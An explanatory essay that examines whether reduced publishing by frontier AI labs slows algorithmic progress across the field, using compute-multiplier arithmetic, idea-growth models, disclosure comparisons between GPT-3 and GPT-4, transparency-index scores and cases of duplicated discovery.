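# Whether Secrecy at AI Labs Slows Algorithmic Progress Across the Field

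## Algorithmic progress and what secrecy could change

Large language models have improved partly because developers train them with far more computing power than they did a few years ago, and partly because of algorithmic progress, which means better methods or data that let a model reach the same performance with less computing power. Until about 2020, frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, published most of their training methods. They have published fewer since. Some researchers expect this to slow everyone down, and others think it hardly matters. Much of the disagreement depends on what would slow down, and for whom.

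### Compute, multipliers and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, it is approximately six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6×10^24 FLOP.

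Suppose such a model reaches a certain score on a test. Its developer then finds a better way to filter the training text and reaches the same score with 2×10^24 FLOP. The filter has a compute multiplier of 3, since a third of the compute now suffices. If the developer uses the full 6×10^24 FLOP with the new filter, it gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 1.8×10^25 FLOP. This larger figure is the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers of the methods in use. If the developer adds another method with a multiplier of 2 and the two methods don't interfere, the combined multiplier is 6 and reaching the original score takes only 10^24 FLOP.

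Some real multipliers fall in this range. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this rule cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of 2 to 4. It also estimates that all improvements together halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

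Some multipliers depend on how much compute is used, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they displaced, and found that the gain grows with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives multipliers of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3×10^16 FLOP. So a small developer that learns a large rival's method may get less from it than the rival does. Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, also distorts the accounting. The student's FLOP total leaves out the compute used for the teacher, so the student looks remarkably efficient, although its developer might never have reached that level if nobody had trained the teacher.

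### Whose progress

Imagine three developers named Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has the data filter, with its multiplier of 3, and Birch has the other method, with its multiplier of 2. Both keep their methods private, and Cedar has neither. The leading developer therefore has a multiplier of 3, and the median developer has a multiplier of 2. The two methods together would give a multiplier of 6, but no company can build a model with that multiplier because none has both.

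People use "the rate of algorithmic progress" for the growth of any of these measures, which can change at different rates. If Birch publishes, Alder goes to 6 and Cedar to 2. The median stays at 2, and the pooled stock stays at 6 because nobody has discovered anything new. If Alder publishes instead, Birch jumps to 6 and overtakes it, which helps explain why Alder doesn't publish. If Alder and Birch had each spent a year finding the same filter, the pooled stock would be 3, and one lab's year of work would have been redundant.

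The field-wide rate is the speed of algorithmic progress across all developers, not just the leader. It can be measured by the median developer's progress, which reflects how fast better methods come into use, or by growth in the pooled stock of methods known to any developer, which reflects how fast they are discovered. Secrecy could slow use considerably while barely slowing discovery.

Public data rarely distinguish between these. Ho and colleagues fitted a model in which efficiency rises with the calendar date at the same rate for every developer. Anson Ho has since written for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal software quality across labs is clearly false. He also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that true growth might be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers estimated.

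*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* also distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed for a capability already reached, and anyone can estimate it from release dates, test scores and compute figures. Frontier progress is harder to estimate because it requires guessing how well old methods would have performed with amounts of compute that nobody tried. Catch-up may be faster than frontier progress because followers distill the leader's model, or simply because the leader has shown that the capability is possible. A high catch-up rate is therefore compatible with slow discovery.

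Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closer to the measure one would want. They split the differences in test scores among 809 models into the effects of compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to each model. The developer effect is a company's proprietary advantage, meaning the efficiency it has that others lack at the same compute and date. They define shared progress as the average gain over time at a given level of compute. This average still doesn't measure the pooled stock of methods across companies, because methods held by different companies may never be combined in one released model.

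### The growth equation for ideas

Economists treat ideas as unlike other goods because one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from another's. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the case of a chip design: ten factories can use it, and nobody has to invent it ten times. The standard equation for how a stock of ideas grows is older. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, arrived at it by modifying an earlier model whose predictions about the effect of scale did not fit the record of industrialised economies:

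dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, so tripling A cuts the compute needed to a third. Effective compute is A times training compute. The constant δ represents how productive research is in general.

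S is research effort, which in an AI company means researchers, the compute for their experiments and, lately, AI systems that do some of the research. The exponent λ determines how much output rises when effort rises. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4, following work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and at that value doubling the effort raises output by only about 68%. The shortfall represents researchers duplicating one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes.

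The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects researchers' productivity. If it is positive, old ideas make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". If it is negative, the easy ideas have already been found and each new one takes more work.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ · S^λ · A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, the same research effort produces slower percentage growth as A rises, so steady growth needs ever more effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that this holds in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that historical estimates suggest the same for software and AI. In the long run, A grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of S. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is central to how such models behave over time, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The figures in *Preparing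 for the Intelligence Explosion* put it at about 0.3 for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for AI, on the rough assumption that efficiency and research effort both triple every year.

The constant δ does not appear in the long-run growth rate. If secrecy wastes a fixed share of everyone's effort, and effort keeps growing as before, the growth rate dips and then returns to its old value, but the field stays a constant factor behind where it would have been without secrecy. Measuring only the growth rate some years later would therefore miss the effect.

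### What secrecy does to the equation

The equation has a single A, which every researcher can draw on. For machine learning that used to be a reasonable assumption. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) made it when estimating how deep learning produces ideas, and justified it by the field's open research norms, adding that companies known for silence about their technology were still relatively open about AI research. Under complete secrecy each developer i has only its own effort and its own stock:

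dA_i/dt = δ · S_i^λ · A_i^φ

In practice, secrecy is partial, so A_i also includes what rivals disclose in papers, technical reports, code or model weights, as well as spillovers, which are knowledge a developer uses without having paid for the research. How far A_i falls short of the pooled stock depends on how much of the rivals' knowledge gets out and how quickly.

Adding up the developers' separate outputs overstates the field's progress under secrecy, unless separation leads them to pursue different research directions. With four equal developers, equal stocks and λ = 3/4, the sum is 41% more than one pooled effort would yield. But λ is below 1 because researchers' work overlaps, and it would still overlap if they worked separately and couldn't see each other's results.

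A developer that is behind can also look very productive when it is only rediscovering what its rivals already know. For any φ below 1, a smaller stock grows by a larger percentage at the same effort, because more of the easy discoveries are still to be made.

### Two expectations

Secrecy could slow the field by making labs repeat each other's work. If Alder's filter stays private, Birch has to rediscover it or do without. Rediscovery can take a lot of compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Failed experiments stay private too, so rivals explore the same dead ends. Secrecy could also slow the spread of new methods. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation as a series of records, in which a visible record solution speeds up the next one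 because others adopt it and test improvements to its parts. The paper extends this to frontier AI and predicts that open ecosystems will accumulate advances faster. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* makes a stronger claim, describing receding openness as the loss of the foundation of scientific progress, though it was written by a university institute on behalf of university research.

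The opposite view is that secrecy matters little, because a few well-funded developers make most of the advances and cannot keep them secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Testing a method at scale takes a lot of compute, so a small developer might have little to add even if it could read every internal memo. Knowledge also spreads through gossip and job changes, and researchers elsewhere reconstruct methods from public hints. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also notes that information about AI improvements leaks quickly and that others have replicated breakthroughs from very little of it. On this view, the field's combined algorithmic knowledge would grow at about the same speed if the leading companies published everything.

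The argument from concentration is weaker than it seems, because if three or four companies make most of the advances, secrecy between those companies matters most, and they would repeat each other's experiments. Epoch AI points out that big labs still follow the academic literature and can copy their smaller rivals, so they evidently benefit from what others disclose. The argument from leaks depends on how quickly rivals can use what leaks. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run of perhaps three months to use it, and Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. However, that doubt is about who can compete at the frontier and doesn't settle how secrecy affects the speed of discovery across the field.

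### The world nobody observes

Both expectations compare the field as it is with a world nobody can observe, in which the same developers published more. The years before 2020 are a poor substitute for that world because much else has changed since. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of frontier developers has recently doubled or tripled each year. This added effort raises dA/dt regardless of how much the companies publish. Progress could therefore have sped up after 2020 and still be slower than it would have been with more disclosure.

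Greater openness would also change how much effort labs put into research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a prize and share the dangers of what they build, and compares private frontiers with a single frontier that every lab's research advances for all. In its calibration with three labs, removing only the contest leaves a research share of 0.33%. Open source lowers it to 0.06%, the share the labs would choose if they coordinated. In this model, publication gives every lab the others' findings and removes much of its private incentive to do research, so greater openness could slow the field by shrinking S even while it enlarges every A_i. This result assumes complete and immediate publication, and research that a lab keeps outside the shared frontier restores the private incentive. Companies choose among much milder options, such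 as publishing a paper six months late or not at all, and publishing late may reduce the incentive only slightly.

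## What frontier developers stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 explains how the company built the model, while its 2023 report on GPT-4 is mostly about how well the model performs. Other developers changed less visibly, by delaying papers or not writing them. The evidence about them comes from employees who talked to journalists, and from researchers who count papers or score companies on what they disclose.

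### GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3 in enough detail for a well-funded rival to attempt a copy. It gave the number of layers, the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between adjustments) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) for eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It listed five sources of text and each one's share of the training mix. It also explained how 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, were cut to 570 gigabytes, mainly by keeping pages that resembled high-quality reference texts and removing near-duplicates. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, so readers can calculate that the largest used about 3×10^23 FLOP (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens).

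Even this paper didn't fully identify the model's training data. Two collections of books, which the paper calls only Books1 and Books2, made up 16% of the training mix. OpenAI also didn't release the model's weights.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits most of these subjects, listing the omissions in one sentence that cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons.

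| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers and 96 attention heads; sparse attention in alternate layers | "Transformer-style", with no further detail |
| Training data | Five sources, with token counts and shares | Public data and licensed data, with no sources or amounts |
| Data processing | Main filtering and deduplication steps | Withheld |
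| Hardware | V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft | Withheld |
| Training compute | Calculable from the published figures | Withheld |
| Training method | Batch sizes, learning rates and other settings | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, with no settings |

OpenAI did report that small training runs can forecast the outcome of a much larger one, which would interest a rival planning an expensive run. It took models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their results, where C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But OpenAI didn't explain the methods that made its training so predictable, and its plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can't work out that total from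 them.

Some of the withheld items would help a competitor more than others. Compute multipliers come largely from how a developer prepares its data and trains its model, so withholding those methods makes algorithmic progress harder to copy. Knowing only what chips OpenAI used would help a rival little. Model size and training compute aren't multipliers themselves, but withholding them makes algorithmic progress harder to measure, because outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-4's improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

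### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Other companies besides OpenAI were soon withholding research. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. Google had shared little about how Gemini, its most advanced family of models, works. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

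The best-documented policy change is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Under the new rules, some "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors needed several approvals. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that, according to three former scientists, the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside OpenAI's models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, a restriction that has little to do with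 protecting training methods.

DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

It remains unclear how many papers the rules delayed or stopped. The approval process may well matter more than the embargo, which attracted most of the attention but only delays a paper by six months. The approval process can stop a paper for good or put a researcher off writing it. One researcher still at the lab could not imagine it releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it.

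Critics predicted that progress would slow. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that researchers across industries would have less access to DeepMind's work. She doubted that the lab would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily. She did not estimate the size of the effect, and her small company has an interest in the matter because it builds on other people's research. Her worry applies better to a new transformer or scaling law than to AlphaFold, because the reported embargo covers strategically sensitive work on generative AI, which is quite different from predicting protein structures.

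The rules may also have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep researchers. Nolan reports that the lab's hiring and retention worsened around the same time, and that analysts at the data company Zeki think the rules made it less attractive to researchers who want to publish. Rivals were also offering a lot of money then, so nobody can say how much the rules contributed. Still, companies used to recruit academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, and a lab that breaks that promise has to compete harder on pay.

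### Counting papers

Conference papers provide some evidence that companies are publishing less. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among empirical papers, the share with at least one author working in industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since.

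Companies could have published as many papers as before, or more, and still have lost share to universities, because the five conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. The definition is also broad. A paper by four academics and one company researcher counts, even if it has nothing to do with the company's best models.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used a narrower measure, the share of papers that acknowledge company funding. Among about 49,800 papers at ten conferences, that share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. They describe this as a decline of 14%, which is a relative figure; the share fell by only about two percentage points. The measure misses a good deal of company funding because authors sometimes don't mention it.

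The data also stop in 2022, before the GPT-4 report and well before DeepMind's new rules. The decline may partly reflect companies starting to put their reports on preprint servers and their own websites, which avoids the effort and delay of peer review. A paper on a company website can contain as much detail as one in conference proceedings. The GPT-4 report contained less because OpenAI chose to leave details out, not because of where the report appeared.

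Coakley and colleagues also found what looks like a trend toward openness. The proportion of empirical papers that offered their code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and since 2018 industry-affiliated papers have tended to document their experiments more thoroughly than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now publish less and choose work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. The work they still submit may be close to ordinary academic research, and they have little reason to hide the code for it. The study can't confirm this because it has no record of what companies chose not to publish.

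A larger problem is that paper counts count every paper equally, while the value of AI research is concentrated in a few. In 2022 DeepMind alone produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted, a news site about European startups. The Chinchilla scaling law, with its multiplier of two to four, came from one DeepMind paper that year. If companies had withheld ten more papers from the five conferences in 2024, the industry-affiliated share would have dropped by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even if one of them had been as important as Chinchilla.

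Weighting papers by citations helps only with papers that were published. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none, so an unpublished industry paper is probably a bigger loss than an average one. You also can't tell from paper counts whether published papers leave out the useful parts. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford who helped set up an index of transparency in AI, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published many papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked.

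### The transparency index

The index that Zhang helped set up comes closer to measuring what a company reveals about its best model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, giving a point for each item on which the company disclosed enough about its flagship model and practices. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

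The method changed each time, which makes the sharp rise and fall harder to interpret. In 2023 the team used only information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 the team revised the items and scored some companies for the first time. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), all four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored in the bottom half.

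Changes within a single company are more informative, though the revised items affect those too. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6 and OpenAI's by 14. Meta, which had been the most open of the large American developers, fell from 60 to 31 and published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Some companies stopped disclosing kinds of information they had given before. AI21 Labs reported 6×10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, although it was among the three highest scorers.

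A company's total transparency score is a poor measure of how much of its research rivals can use. Only 34 of the 100 items in 2025 concern what goes into a model, such as data, compute and labour. The rest cover matters like risk evaluations, usage policies and effects on society. Three items deal with how a company processes its data, and the imaginary developer Alder's filter would fall under these. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could gain points by writing better usage policies without revealing how they train their models. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses score far higher, and according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* the gap is widest on the items about inputs, where they receive around five times as many points as other developers. IBM had the highest score ever, 95, but its disclosures are unlikely to provide the next compute multiplier for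 frontier models.

The index also has no baseline from the open years, because its first edition came out in October 2023, seven months after the GPT-4 report. OpenAI had by then withheld GPT-4's data size. Stanford CRFM's scorecard, *OpenAI: GPT-4*, gives zero points for that item and quotes the refusal in OpenAI's report as the justification. A token count rounded to one significant figure would have met that part of the standard, and Brown and colleagues had earlier given one for each of their five sources.

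### What they still publish

Safety research is the main exception to the decline in publishing. Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it was still committed to publishing all of its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 report omitted the model's size but came with an extensive account of its risks. Google DeepMind has agreed to publish jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists monitoring models' written reasoning as one of the first subjects.

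Safety papers probably improve other labs' efficiency less than the papers that companies withhold would, although the categories overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model further, made GPT-4 more factual and better at following instructions. A paper on such a technique would help a rival build a better product but save it little compute, because OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from the earlier training on text and barely changed with this step.

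Companies also still publish some work on mathematics and model design. Google DeepMind described AlphaProof, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs, in the journal *Nature* in November 2025, more than a year after announcing its results. Meta published V-JEPA, a design for learning from video, in February 2024, when other developers were already disclosing less.

Several developers release open-weight models, often smaller than their best ones. Anyone can run such a model, study it and train it further, but the weights don't show which data the developer chose or which experiments failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, an average of only 30 points.

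### Commercial and safety motives

OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, but didn't say which reason applied to which detail. The commercial motive is easier to identify at Anthropic, which called its reasons competitive, and at DeepMind. DeepMind has reportedly been reluctant to publish studies of Gemini's weaknesses, which is hard to explain on safety grounds because outsiders would generally be safer knowing about those weaknesses.

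Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then its chief executive, also complained about unfairness. In an interview with *Time* magazine in January 2023, two months before the GPT-4 report, he objected to "freeloaders", including some states, who read the field's published research without contributing to it. His complaint had merit. Josh Albrecht, the technology chief of the AI startup Imbue, told Albergotti a year later that most of the largest and most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or from universities. A lab that publishes while its rivals don't gives them its multipliers and gets none of theirs in return, so each developer that stops publishing puts those that still publish at a greater disadvantage.

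The usual safety argument concerns model weights. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti cites, warns that people can download an open model, disable its safety features and misuse it. This argument does not obviously apply to a paper about filtering training data. To withhold that paper on safety grounds, a company would have to argue that faster progress is itself dangerous, or that the method would let reckless developers build systems they otherwise couldn't. Hassabis came close to the first argument in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), saying it might be good that AI was not advancing as fast as it could, because society has much to work out first. But he blamed commercial pressure for the decline in sharing, and called the decline a shame, though an understandable one.

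A company's motive for secrecy affects how much the field loses. A company that keeps secrets for commercial reasons will withhold the results most useful to its competitors, so the field loses more than the number of missing papers suggests. It will also tend to publish those results once rivals have caught up. A company concerned only with safety would have no reason to choose what to publish this way, and might withhold a dangerous result even if it saved no compute.

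The two motives came into conflict in October 2026, over the outside evaluators who check frontier models for dangerous behaviour. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the negotiations. They said that until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised evaluators a free hand the month before. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having lab staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

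Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, and that it kept a right to review and approve reports only when working with new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts. One of the two sources thought Anthropic's position had shifted by October 8.

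Anthropic and OpenAI evidently take these precautions because they think they have secrets that rivals don't yet know. Employees of the top labs have told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference to AI progress, because people change jobs so often that the companies might as well publish. If that were entirely true, the two companies would have little to protect from a visiting evaluator. Their secrets may last only a few months, but a lead that short can be worth a great deal to one company, even if it makes little difference to the speed of the whole field.

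## Repeated work and delayed knowledge

The harm a few months of secrecy does to the field depends on whether rivals spend that time rediscovering the method or waiting to start on an advance that needs it. Public data show neither kind of harm, but simple models with invented numbers give an idea of how large each could be.

### Five developers and a thousand ideas

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 1,000 candidate ideas for training models more efficiently, and that 2% of them work, each with a compute multiplier of 1.2. Five developers each pick 200 ideas at random, test them, and tell the others nothing.

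Each developer has a 0.8 chance of missing any given idea, so all five miss it with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The five therefore run 1,000 tests but cover only about 672 distinct ideas, and the other 328 tests are repeats. Each developer knows only the results of its own 200 tests. On average these include four successes, which give it a multiplier of 1.2^4, or about 2.1. If the five pooled their results, they would have about 13.4 successes and a multiplier of about 11.6. If they had divided up the list beforehand to avoid repeats, they would have found all 20 successes and reached a multiplier of about 38.

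Publishing everything at the end would raise each developer from 2.1 to 11.6, but not to 38, because the developers would already have used their compute on repeated tests. To avoid the repeats, they would need to know what their rivals were testing before choosing their own tests. Labs didn't generally share their plans that early even before 2020, when they mostly published after finishing the work, so 11.6 represents an open field more fairly than 38.

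*A small observation about the AI arms race* points out that capabilities could rise much faster than people expected if the top labs kept their insights from leaking and then decided to cooperate when very advanced AI was close. In this example, pooling insights would immediately multiply each developer's efficiency by 5.6.

These gaps are so large partly because the example lets all the gains multiply. Real methods overlap. Two data filters may remove mostly the same bad text, so a developer that has one gains little from the other. Suppose the 20 good ideas fall into five groups of four, and a developer that has one idea from a group gains nothing from the other three. The multipliers then come out much closer together:

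| Results available | Distinct ideas tested | Successes | Multiplier if gains multiply | Multiplier if gains overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's own | 200 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| All five developers', pooled | 672 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| Coordinated search | 1,000 | 20 | 38 | 2.5 |

With this much overlap, a developer working alone is about 30% less efficient than it would be with everyone's results, rather than 82% less. Coordination adds almost nothing. The grouping is as arbitrary as the assumption that gains never overlap, and the real amount of overlap is probably somewhere between the two. Some methods may also work better together than apart, which would make pooling more valuable.

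Researchers at different developers have read many of the same papers and are likely to start with the ideas that look most promising, so developers don't choose ideas at random. If five developers each tested the same 200 ideas, 800 of their 1,000 tests would be repeats, but pooling the results would teach none of them anything new. A field can therefore waste most of its experiments and still gain little from publishing the results afterwards.

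The growth equation for ideas gives a smaller estimate of the slowdown if developers eventually learn each other's results and secrecy wastes only the 33% of research effort spent on repeated work. With returns to research effort of 1, the field ends up with about two-thirds of the efficiency it would otherwise have had. If efficiency triples every year, that is a permanent delay of a little over four months.

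### What the experiments cost

Repeating another lab's work is expensive only if testing is expensive. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It started from reports of the company's total compute spending and calculated what the final runs of its released models had cost. The rest includes the trial runs that prepare for a final run, often called derisking runs.

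In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) did a similar calculation for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These proportions are fairly close to OpenAI's, even though OpenAI spent $5 billion in a year and the other two spent $216 million and $141 million.

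Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. The figures are in dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

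A company that could learn from the leaders what works would need fewer experiments and could put more of its compute into final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax might fit it but Z.ai doesn't. With three companies and wide error bars, they draw no firm conclusion. MiniMax and Z.ai each used more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs, so whatever they learned from the leaders didn't spare them most of the work. Some of that work would be necessary even if everyone published, because a method that works with one company's data and code may need retuning for another's. The accounts don't show how much of the rest repeated what a rival already knew.

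If a third of OpenAI's other research spending in 2024 went to repeats, as in the example with random choices, the company wasted about $1.5 billion. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, although much of that will go to serving customers.

### Failures that stay private

In the example, 98% of tests fail, so most of what a developer learns is what not to try. Suppose the five developers publish their successes but not their failures. Each can then rule out only the ideas it has tested itself and the successes it has read about. Nearly 60% of the ideas left on its list have already failed a rival's tests. If the developers published their failures too, they could all move on to the 328 ideas that nobody has tried.

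Companies have little reason to announce failures, even when they announce successes. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it tried 100 problems to solve ten, the real cost was up to $20,000 per solution, and a rival trying its own model on such problems wouldn't know which 90 to avoid.

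Returning to the publishing habits of 2019 would remove only part of this waste, because academic papers don't report many failures either. But researchers who are free to talk about their work can warn each other informally about failed approaches, which researchers at secretive companies can't do without breaking the rules.

### Finding the same thing at the same time

If two companies privately discover the same training method, outsiders will learn of the duplication only if both disclose it. Mathematics provides better evidence of duplicated work, because AI companies like to publish proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science.

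The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition lists three variables with a value for each, and is met when at least one of them has its listed value. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods exist, but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard.

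OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Anthropic posted its own the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both companies' algorithms can also do the harder task of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, and both companies wrote versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. The two companies had therefore done much of the same work, including the formal checking, within weeks of each other.

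Other people quickly built on the proofs once they were public. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also gives a faster way to simulate certain theoretical machines. They could hardly have started this work while the companies kept the results secret.

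Training methods differ from mathematics in several ways, however. The hypothesis was famous, so any company with a strong enough model was likely to try to refute it, whereas nobody has a list of undiscovered compute multipliers. A computer can check a proof, but a company may need large, expensive runs to find out whether a training method works at scale. Companies also gain prestige by publishing proofs, so the coincidence became public. The refutations show that separate labs can reach the same result almost simultaneously, but not how often this happens with training methods.

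Simultaneous discovery isn't always due to secrecy, either. *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (Hall, 2026) describes two papers that reached a preprint server three hours apart in July 2026. One was by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai of the University of California. Both papers solved the same problem in quantum cryptography and credited the core ideas to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. These academics had intended to publish all along, and Ragavan and Sahai both started working on the problem because they heard it discussed openly at the same institute that month.

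As developers hand more of their research to AI systems, they may choose the same experiments more often than their human researchers would have, if those systems have similar ideas about what to try.

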